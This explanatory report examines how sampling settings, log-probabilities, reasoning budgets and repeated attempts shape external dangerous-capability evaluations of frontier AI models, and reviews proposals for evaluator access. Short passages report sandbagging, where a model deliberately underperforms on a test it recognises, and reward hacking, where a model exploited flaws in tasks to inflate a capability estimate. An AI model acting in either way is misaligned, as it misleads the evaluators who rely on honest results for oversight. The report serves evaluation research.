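# Sampling settings, log-probabilities and reasoning budgets in external evaluations of frontier AI models

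## How a model produces an answer and what an evaluator can set

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working out how to make a biological weapon. It consists of a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at the developer Google DeepMind choose tasks that stand in for the feared misuse, then see whether they can get the model to score highly on them. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, run such tests themselves and also let outside evaluators, such as government institutes and independent research organisations, run them.

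The score matters because it helps show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which its developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) places this threshold at the point where a capability makes a threat more likely, and recommends that evaluators set it while designing the test to avoid disputes once the results are in. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI's two newest models both reached the company's "critical" level in cybersecurity and its "high" level in biology and chemistry, so OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters.

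An evaluation can overstate a model's dangerous capabilities, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call a "false positive" in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, or miss a capability the model has, which they call a "false negative". A false positive leads the developer to add unneeded safeguards, while a false negative can lead it to release a dangerous model without safeguards. Shah and colleagues note that developers typically use these tests to argue that a model lacks the ability to do harm and so needs no safeguards, an argument that has no basis if the result is a false negative.

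Restricted access tends to produce false negatives, where an evaluator concludes that a model lacks an ability it has. A model that completes a task can do it, whatever the settings were, unless the scoring was faulty or the answer leaked into the training data. A failure shows only that the model failed with those settings, that many attempts and that much time to reason. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both false positives and false negatives, since evaluators could rerun their tests and design them better. That seems right, but evaluators with too few attempts or too little reasoning time will mostly miss successes.

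Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of, and it is the main defence against missing a capability. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises elicitation to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". Its examples are prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and tool use. The review gives the framework half marks on this point because the developer offers no evidence that its efforts would match those of a real attacker. The developer's examples also leave out the settings used to generate the model's answers.

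### From prompt to answer

A language model generates text in a loop, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model may handle as "com", "put" and "ation".

1. The evaluator sends a prompt, and software splits it into tokens.
2. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score for how well that token would continue the text.
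3. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. A sampling algorithm picks one token, usually by a random draw in which each token's chance is its probability.
5. The software adds that token to the text and the loop returns to step 2. It stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Temperature enters at step 3. It is a number, T, that divides every logit before the softmax:

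$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i its probability. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the leading token gets 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. The same arithmetic at other temperatures gives these rounded values:

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
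|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. If the right solution to a task starts with the least likely token, moving from T = 0.5 to T = 2 makes that start almost twelve times as likely, but it also makes bad tokens more likely at every later step. The formula is undefined at T = 0, where by convention the sampling algorithm always takes the token with the highest logit, as Bucknall and Trager explain. Interfaces often offer two further settings, top_p and top_k, which exclude the least likely tokens from sampling.

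Because step 4 is a random draw, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Each complete answer is a sample, and any score is an estimate from the samples the evaluator drew.

The probabilities themselves carry more information than the token that wins the draw. Engineers usually handle them as log-probabilities, the natural logarithm of each probability. In the example at T = 1 the three tokens have log-probabilities of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Zero would mean certainty, and the further below zero, the less likely the token. The log-probability of a whole sequence y following a prompt x is the sum over its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

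$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95. The log-probabilities sum to about −10.3, so the chance of producing that exact text is roughly one in 28,500. An evaluator would have to draw tens of thousands of samples to expect to see it once, but can calculate its probability by adding 200 numbers if the log-probabilities are available. Evaluators rarely care about the exact text, though, since a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Bucknall and Trager list several ways for an interface to return log-probabilities: for a token the user names, for each token the model produced, or for the few most likely tokens at each position.

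### Reasoning tokens

A reasoning model uses the same loop, but it generates tokens to work through the problem before it generates the answer. The answer depends on those reasoning tokens just as it depends on the prompt. They can make up most of the output. In one example in OpenAI's customer guide, *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens. OpenAI puts the usual number of reasoning tokens at a few hundred to tens of thousands.

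Customers pay for reasoning tokens but often cannot read them. OpenAI withholds the raw text and offers a summary on request. According to documentation from the software company Docker, Anthropic's newer Claude models also hide their reasoning by default and can return a summary instead.

Two settings control how much a model reasons. The first is reasoning effort, a level such as low, high or max that the model uses to adjust how much it reasons. Anthropic's guide *Effort* describes this setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The second is a strict cap on total output, which covers the reasoning and the answer together. OpenAI has a similar cap and warns that a model may hit it before producing any visible answer, so it advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. If an evaluator marks such an empty reply as a failure, the result reflects the cap rather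 than the model's ability.

Effort levels are also a poor unit of measurement. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Claude Sonnet 5, so the same level produces a different amount of reasoning in each. The default level is high on Claude Opus 5 but medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so an evaluator who compares those two models without setting the level is comparing them at different levels.

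### Where a developer can restrict each control

An evaluator can set the number of samples, the temperature and the amount of reasoning, and can view the log-probabilities. The developer runs the interface and can restrict all four in different ways.

Rate limits and price restrict how many samples an evaluator can draw. Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits on a commercially available model may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for its current flagship, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. At that price, an answer of 25,000 tokens costs $1, and 100 samples of that length for each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000 unless the developer waives the bill.

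An evaluator cannot always set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the model family, tells customers to remove temperature and top_p from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that guide, has no "none" level, so its customers cannot set the temperature. Docker reports that Anthropic requires a temperature of exactly 1 when a customer turns on extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a reasoning mode. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature, and a request that includes one goes through with the value silently ignored. This is worse for an evaluator than an error message, because the published report may state a temperature that never took effect.

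A missing effort level or token cap restricts an evaluator's control over reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has no "none" level, so an evaluator cannot compare the model with and without reasoning. *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, lists an explicit budget of reasoning tokens as unsupported on several recent Claude models. A request that includes one returns an error, so the evaluator can control reasoning only through the effort setting. A capability test would suffer more if the highest level were missing. Anthropic recommends reserving the max level of Claude Fable 5.2 for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where cost does not matter, and paying customers can select it. Even the top level may not show everything a model can do, since OpenAI sells a "pro" mode on its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models that does more work on an answer and is independent of the effort setting.

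A developer can choose not to return log-probabilities in a model's reply. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide tells customers not to request them, or set temperature, unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra has no "none" level, so no setting of the public interface returns its log-probabilities. A smaller relative such as GPT-6.1 Terra does have that level, but a customer who wants log-probabilities must switch reasoning off, and the values then describe the model in what is probably its weaker state.

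All of this describes what ordinary customers get. A developer can open settings for an evaluator that it closes to the public.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Writers on AI auditing use terms from software testing to classify how much access an evaluator has to a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which the sampling algorithm draws. White-box access is full access, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper also describes an arrangement just short of white-box access, in which evaluators can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy it.

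This scheme classes log-probabilities as grey-box access, as do Charnock and colleagues. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also separates access to log-probabilities from black-box access, which it considers the minimum for an informative audit. The other controls fit the scheme less well. Charnock and colleagues list the choice of sampling algorithm and its parameters as grey-box, even though changing the temperature reveals nothing about a model's internals. Their table of model access has no entry for the number of samples or for reasoning effort.

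Two evaluators can both truthfully report black-box access even if one draws a single answer per task at low effort and the other draws a hundred at max effort. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can interpret an audit properly only if they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used. For the four controls, readers need to know the values and who chose them. Even then, they face the harder question of how far a result obtained under someone else's settings shows what the model can do.

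## What has been proposed for evaluators

Researchers have asked developers for some of these controls since at least 2023, usually in longer lists that also cover fine-tuning and information about a model's training. The early lists leave out reasoning budgets because they predate reasoning models.

### A research API

Bucknall and Trager set out to find the least access that would let outside researchers do useful safety work. They sorted access into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having background material such as training data. Their sampling category has three parts:

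- **Basic sampling:** the researcher sends prompts automatically and gets text back.
- **Logits and probabilities:** the researcher also sees the scores behind each token.
- **Sampling algorithms:** the researcher chooses the rule that picks each token and adjusts its parameters, such as temperature.

To see which of these were used in practice, they collected safety papers that five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published since 2020. They added papers that cited those, for a total of 66, and coded each one by hand. Almost every paper sampled from a model. Fifteen were about evaluation, and five of those worked only through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send prompts to a model. Only one of the other 51 papers did the same.

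Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. At the time, evaluators mostly observed how a model responded to a prompt, and one interviewee saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in this work. They conclude that basic sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning, is enough for many current evaluations but may not be enough for similar evaluations of future models.

This finding is the best evidence against treating log-probabilities as essential, but it is limited because published papers show only what researchers managed to do with the access they had. Nobody can publish an evaluation that depends on logits if the API withholds them, and seven of the 12 interviewees said that access can decide whether an academic project happens at all. The finding also assumes that researchers can sample extensively, which was already a problem in 2023. A doctoral student who designed evaluations told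 the interviewers that getting statistically significant results gets expensive.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build "research APIs" for trusted outsiders, offering everything in the commercial API plus more information about each model, old versions that stay available, fine-tuning, families of related models, and logits with a choice of sampling algorithms. They say researchers need output probabilities to calculate cross-entropy loss and perplexity, two standard measures of how well a model predicts a text, and that logits matter most for research on how models cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs. They also say sampling settings can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so anyone evaluating its capabilities or safety needs to see the whole range. Their case for temperature control therefore applies more directly to dangerous capability tests than their case for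 logits does.

Developers would reserve the more sensitive features for trusted researchers, such as those who had signed confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the developer's own research could decide who qualified. Bucknall and Trager leave out any view of a model's weights or internal activity because they consider these too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature.

### The case against black-box audits

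Casper and colleagues want auditors to go well beyond sampling, partly because ordinary prompts do not reach some behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite them for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off). An evaluator cannot try every prompt, so the result depends heavily on which ones they think of.

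Drawing more samples from one prompt does little to reveal behaviour that only a different prompt triggers, such as a backdoor. Raising the temperature or the reasoning effort has the same limitation. Evaluators with deeper access can fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses, or examine its internal activity for signs of a behaviour without finding the prompt that triggers it.

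Casper and colleagues expect developers to object that giving auditors more than black-box access would expose their models to theft. They answer that auditors can run some grey-box and white-box methods through an API without receiving the weights, and can also work on the developer's premises under legal and physical safeguards.

The argument supports white-box access far more than the four controls, because only one of them, log-probabilities, gives the auditor more than black-box access. According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods had proved most useful on openly available models, and as of January 2026 no external evaluator had piloted them on a closed one, which leaves a gap in the evidence.

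In a dangerous capability test, the evaluator usually knows what to ask for. If the task is to break into a test network, the prompt can say so, and the number of attempts and the reasoning budget may matter more than a search for unknown triggers. The exception is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it recognises the test, and more attempts may not reveal what it can do.

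### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues turn the earlier lists into three levels that evaluators and developers can refer to when they negotiate. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. Each level includes everything in the one below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
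|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, versions from different stages of training, versions without harmlessness training, the text of the model's reasoning, safety filters on or off | Choice of sampling algorithm and its parameters, log-probabilities, fine-tuning, responses of the safety filters | Full access to logits and internal activity, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, full access to the safety filters |
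| Information about the deployed settings | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling parameters and other settings used to run the model | Design of the software around the model |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

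Evaluators first get temperature control and log-probabilities at AL2. Charnock and colleagues call this level the state of the art and "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today". They think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to deal with any that remain. They also expect log-probabilities to reduce the variance of results, so an evaluator with little time could reach a firm result from fewer samples.

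The proposal's evidence that AL2 is achievable consists largely of precedents. For safety filters, it cites 2025 documents describing how OpenAI and Anthropic gave government institutes in Britain and the United States access to several versions of the filters and to details such as filter scores. The precedents for the other forms of model access in AL2 date from 2022 and 2023. By then, developers had let outsiders fine-tune models, change some sampling parameters and view the log-probabilities of output tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each offered a choice of sampling algorithms. The "state of the art" therefore includes settings that developers offered several years ago and that OpenAI has since closed to ordinary customers of GPT-6 Astra. These older precedents show that an interface can provide the controls, but they are weaker evidence that a developer would provide them now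 on a model that reasons before it answers.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the lowest appropriate level for a frontier model, and it includes neither temperature control nor log-probabilities. It also doesn't require the developer to tell the evaluator which sampling parameters the public version uses. Calling temperature control or log-probabilities a minimum requirement therefore goes further than the paper does. The paper does support the claim that developers could grant them, and it recommends AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.

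The taxonomy places temperature control above AL1, probably because the paper labels sampling algorithms grey-box. This is odd, because an AL1 evaluator can already test a model without its harmlessness training and switch off its safety filters, which is surely more sensitive than changing a temperature. Charnock and colleagues sorted the items using existing literature, expert discussions and the definitions in the EU's code of practice. They describe the taxonomy as a menu and accept different levels of access on different dimensions, so a developer could move temperature control down to AL1 without also moving log-probabilities or fine-tuning.

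The levels don't specify the number of samples or the reasoning effort. Twenty business days give an evaluator time to repeat tests, but the evaluator isn't guaranteed the computing power to do so or access to the highest effort setting. A developer could grant everything in AL3 and still cap each answer at a few thousand tokens.

### The EU's code and the evaluators' standard

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would cover about 5 to 15 developers.

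The *Safety & Security Chapter* treats the amount of computation a model gets while answering as relevant to risk. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, a recital tells developers to consider "the computing resources available at inference time", meaning when the trained model is run, because these affect what the model does. The phrase covers both long reasoning and repeated attempts. Another passage gives inference compute as an example of what can trigger a new round of lighter tests, so a developer could schedule new tests when it adds a higher effort level to an existing model.

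Appendix 3 sets the standards for full evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 as requiring "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that match both what potential misusers could do and how people will use the model. Its examples include adapting test-time compute (another name for inference compute), rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The institute treats a pass@5 result, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, as an example of adapting test-time compute. On that reading, the requirement covers the number of samples as well as the length of the reasoning.

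The duty falls on the developer, however, and concerns how evaluators run a test, so it does not by itself entitle an outside evaluator to choose the budget. Outsiders' access comes under Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises as requiring "adequate access" for independent external evaluators, for example to activations (the model's internal activity), gradients, logits, chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Developers need not use external evaluators if they have already shown the model to be comparably safe to an earlier one, or if reasonable efforts fail to find any.

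The examples of access include logits, and the examples of elicitation include test-time compute and rate limits. Neither list includes temperature or reasoning effort. An evaluator with the logits of every token could calculate the probabilities at any temperature, but would still need to control sampling to see whole answers at that temperature.

Charnock and colleagues believe their levels correspond to the Code's standards of appropriate access: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently, and some of their interpretation takes several steps of inference. For example, the Code requires developers to share versions with few safety mitigations when outsiders monitor a model after its release. Charnock and colleagues infer that developers probably also have to share these versions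 with evaluators before release, since the security risks and costs are similar.

The Code gives some reason to set the minimum higher than Charnock and colleagues do. Its opening recital says that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If AL2 is the state of the art, as Charnock and colleagues say, then developers would often have to give evaluators AL2 access, including temperature control and log-probabilities. The Code's examples of adequate access also support a higher minimum, since they include logits, gradients and activations, and the paper reserves full access to all three for AL3. But "often" allows exceptions and the examples are not requirements, so the Code doesn't settle whether developers must provide these controls.

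In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues quote it as setting "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, system prompts, information about training, the developer's own test results and details of known vulnerabilities. The passages they quote do not mention temperature, reasoning effort or log-probabilities.

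What counts as "sufficient" access depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do could argue that access is insufficient without the highest effort level. The developer could reply that the characteristic being tested is how the model performs at its default setting. The quoted sentence does not resolve this disagreement.

AEF-1's rule on fine-tuning is more concrete. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can. The same principle could extend to the other settings, giving evaluators at least the effort levels and token limits that paying customers get. That would rule out the worst cases of restricted reasoning, but evaluators still couldn't set the temperature or see log-probabilities if the developer withholds them from everyone.

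### The industry objection

While the Code was still a draft, part of the industry objected to its terms for external evaluators. Microsoft's German subsidiary filed a two-page statement, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, in the German parliament's lobby register and sent it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to the register's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2026). The statement itself names no author.

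Under the second draft, developers were expected to give external evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. The statement says these terms "go far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which developers gave selected assessors access with strict guidelines and confidentiality restrictions. It asks that the Code recognise post-release alternatives that do not need such access, including bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. More broadly, it objects that detailed rules would lock in current practice while safety methods are still changing.

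The appeal to norms is weak on its own, because critics of current practice think the norms are too low. The worry about fixing methods in place is more convincing. For example, a 2023 rule guaranteeing evaluators a choice of temperature would now conflict with interfaces that no longer accept one, and would not cover reasoning effort. A rule guaranteeing a computing budget would have stayed useful for longer, but that is one of the terms the statement opposes.

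Charnock and colleagues' defence of wider access discusses many of the same issues as the statement, though it does not address the statement itself. They accept that log-probabilities could help an evaluator work out details of a model's design, and that wider access takes up staff time. To reduce the security risk, they propose measures including confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and APIs that keep the weights on the developer's servers. To save staff time, they suggest following common standards, which would reduce negotiation, and appointing one person to deal with the evaluator. These are reasonable answers on security and administration, but they do not settle who pays for the computation, which matters most for the number of samples and the length of the reasoning.

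*Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, also treats access as a security question. Its "Access–Risk Matrix" covers risks, their severity and possible controls. The matrix might help a developer decide whether to release log-probabilities, but the paper deliberately does not focus on particular evaluation methods.

The Future of Life Institute lobbied for a stricter Code, with mandatory testing by qualified, independent third parties (Lobbyregister, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes*, 2025). According to Charnock and colleagues, the final text calls for "appropriate" access, a softer term than "non-restrictive". Microsoft has since signed the Code (MLex, *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models*).

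### Matching the budget to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is the proposal that deals most directly with attempts and reasoning. It starts from the conclusion an evaluator wants to draw and works back to the setup that could support it. Much of it concerns the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. The setup also includes the budget and the reasoning effort.

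| Claim | Setup and budget | What the evaluator should report about the budget |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task when the evaluator draws out its best performance | The strongest credible setup, with the budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Budget and effort allowed; tokens, cost and time; why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a set of harnesses fixed in advance | The shared budget, token efficiency or cost, and known limitations |
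| A model's safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary in question | Budget or effort allowed, and how the evaluator built the attack |

The same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Suppose an evaluator gives two models 10,000 tokens per task and neither solves any of the tasks. The result is a fair comparison of the models at that budget, but it is little evidence of whether either could solve the tasks with a million tokens.

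OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when the claim concerns capability. It says that if performance is still improving at the largest budget tested, evaluators should present the score as a lower bound and not as the model's ceiling. This goes further than the AEF-1 wording quoted above because it covers how readers should interpret a result that came from too small a budget.

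The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where evaluators can measure success across repeated attempts. If every attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c/p. A model that solves a task once in a hundred attempts at $2 an attempt has an expected cost of $200 per success. That cost would not stop a serious attacker who could recognise the successful attempt, even though a 1 per cent success rate looks harmless.

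A larger budget does not always make a result more accurate. OpenAI warns that a test of safeguards can overstate the danger if it gives the attacker more resources than the real adversary would have. Evaluators who allow a large budget also have to check how the model succeeded, because some apparent successes are false. METR, an independent research organisation, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

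OpenAI wants future standards to require reports to give the reasoning setting and the budget in turns, tokens, attempts or retries, elapsed time and cost. Its list omits temperature and log-probabilities, which is consistent with its own products, since GPT-6 Astra's public interface offers neither. The other of the two most detailed proposals of 2026, by Charnock and colleagues, instead asks for temperature and log-probabilities.

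Charnock and colleagues tell developers what they could grant evaluators, while OpenAI's list mainly covers what evaluators should disclose, subject to security and confidentiality. OpenAI says that it gives evaluators guidance on getting the most out of its models, and it asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. It does not commit to any minimum number of attempts or tokens. An evaluator given five attempts at medium effort can follow the playbook by reporting those limits, but by OpenAI's own standard could not claim to have measured the most the model can do.

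## How the number of samples changes measured capability

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. What remains is the probability of at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with p = 2% has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. The same model will therefore almost always fail the task if the evaluator allows one attempt, and usually succeed at least once if the evaluator allows 100. For a whole test, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over the tasks. Some researchers call this average coverage.

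### Estimating pass@k

The evaluator doesn't know p. They have n samples, of which c succeeded. The simplest estimate comes from running exactly k attempts per task and checking whether any worked, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn that this can be very noisy. They draw more samples than k and calculate

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

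The denominator counts the ways to choose k of the n samples, and the numerator counts the ways to choose k samples that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k that contain no success. Each group is a set of k independent attempts, so this share is an unbiased estimate of the probability that k attempts all fail.

If 2 of 20 samples succeed and k = 10, a random group of 10 misses both successes with probability (10/20) × (9/19) = 0.24, so the estimate is 0.76. Putting c/n = 0.1 into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. Chen and colleagues show that this second method gives estimates that are too low on average, because underestimating p raises the predicted chance of failure by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. This bias is unsafe in a dangerous capability test because it understates what the model can do.

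The estimator only works for k up to n, and it gets noisier as k approaches n. With p = 10% and 20 samples of one task, formulas in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) give a standard error of 7 percentage points for pass@1 and 33 points for pass@20, where the estimate can only be 0 or 1 because k equals n. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise. Chen and colleagues also kept n well above k, drawing 200 samples per task for values of k up to 100.

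### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

Two models with the same average score on one attempt can have very different scores on fifty, depending on how their successes are spread over the tasks. In each row below, the model solves 2% of tasks on a single attempt.

| Success rates across the tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Rates vary, with many near zero and a few much higher | 2% | 17% | 51% |
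| The model always solves one task in fifty and never solves the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

(The varying rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49, a standard choice for modelling unknown probabilities.) One attempt per task cannot distinguish these cases, and ten attempts barely separate the first two.

Real tests fall between the extremes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 maths problems. If every problem were equally hard, pass@10 would be 96%. Calculated from the measured rate for each problem, it is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. Estimating pass@k from the average pass@1 therefore tends to overstate it for a whole test, while treating pass@1 as the model's ability understates what a user can get from the model by trying repeatedly.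 Drawing repeated samples and recording the number of successes on each task avoids both errors.

### The repeated-sampling experiments

Chen and colleagues introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. They checked each solution with unit tests, small programs that test whether code behaves correctly. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. One example in the paper has a single-sample success probability of 0.005, which gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

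In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on maths, formal proof and coding problems. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each bug report in SWE-bench Lite, a test built from real software projects. Its score rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. At the time, the best system limited to one attempt scored 43%.

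One of the study's smallest models, Google's open Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. That is more than a 300-fold increase, but the figure would have reached about 86% if all the problems had been equally hard for the model. None of the eight models in the even weaker Pythia family solved any of these problems with 10,000 attempts per problem.

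Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a power law, in which the logarithm of coverage changes in proportion to some power of k. This looks odd at first, since for a single task the chance of failure falls exponentially. At p = 50%, every extra attempt halves it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the mix of tasks. The model soon solves the easy ones, and further progress depends on tasks where p is tiny. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large k

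$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \propto k^{-b}$$

They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law at large k implies that kind of concentration of very hard tasks. In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b equals 1. The expected share of unsolved tasks after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so 10 attempts leave about 9% unsolved and 100 leave about 1%. If no task has a very small p, coverage approaches 100% faster than any power law.

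These experiments used models that are now old and weak, but frontier models still gain from retries. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that repair software while operating it through its graphical interface. On 29 tasks involving games, GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% on its first attempt, 58.6% within two attempts and 62.1% within three. It solved 10 tasks (34.5%) on all three attempts and another 8 once or twice, so its average success rate over the three attempts was at least 43.7%. The first attempt fell below that average, so an evaluator who stopped there would have understated even pass@1. On the mobile app tasks, two more attempts added only one repair.

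*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only pass@1, often from a single run, and rarely give the number of runs. It also distinguishes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking workflows, shows that the choice between these metrics can change which model ranks higher. In one setting, with eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none every time, while a Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once and 6 every time. Gemini therefore leads on pass@8, by 76% to 68%, and Opus leads on pass^8, by 24% to 0%. A bank choosing software should care about pass^8, while pass@8 matters to a thief who needs only one success and can tolerate failed attempts.

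Cybersecurity tests provide similar evidence. A joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) ran models repeatedly on Cybench and Intercode, two collections that include hacking challenges. Models solved some tasks on some attempts but failed them on others, and the paper suggests that pass@10 may be a better measure where one success is enough.

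### Who picks out the right answer?

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k samples is correct. This assumes that a verifier, which can be a program, a model or a person, can recognise the correct sample. Two other ways of using many samples make weaker assumptions but usually improve scores less.

| Method | What it assumes | When more samples stop helping |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | A perfect verifier picks out any right answer | When p is negligible on every task still unsolved |
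| Best-of-n | A scorer tends to rank right answers above wrong ones | When wrong answers start to get the top scores |
| Majority voting | Answers are short enough to match exactly, and the right one is the most common | When the most common answer has settled |

Majority voting needs no separate verifier, but it can make a capable model look worse. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, its pass@10 is 97%, but a vote over many samples will almost always return the wrong answer. Voting is also useless for long programs or laboratory protocols, because no two samples are likely to match.

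Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 samples on maths problems raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) chose the answer, accuracy rose at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in code. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests picked the answer, but only 44.5% when the answer was the sample with the highest average log-probability per token.

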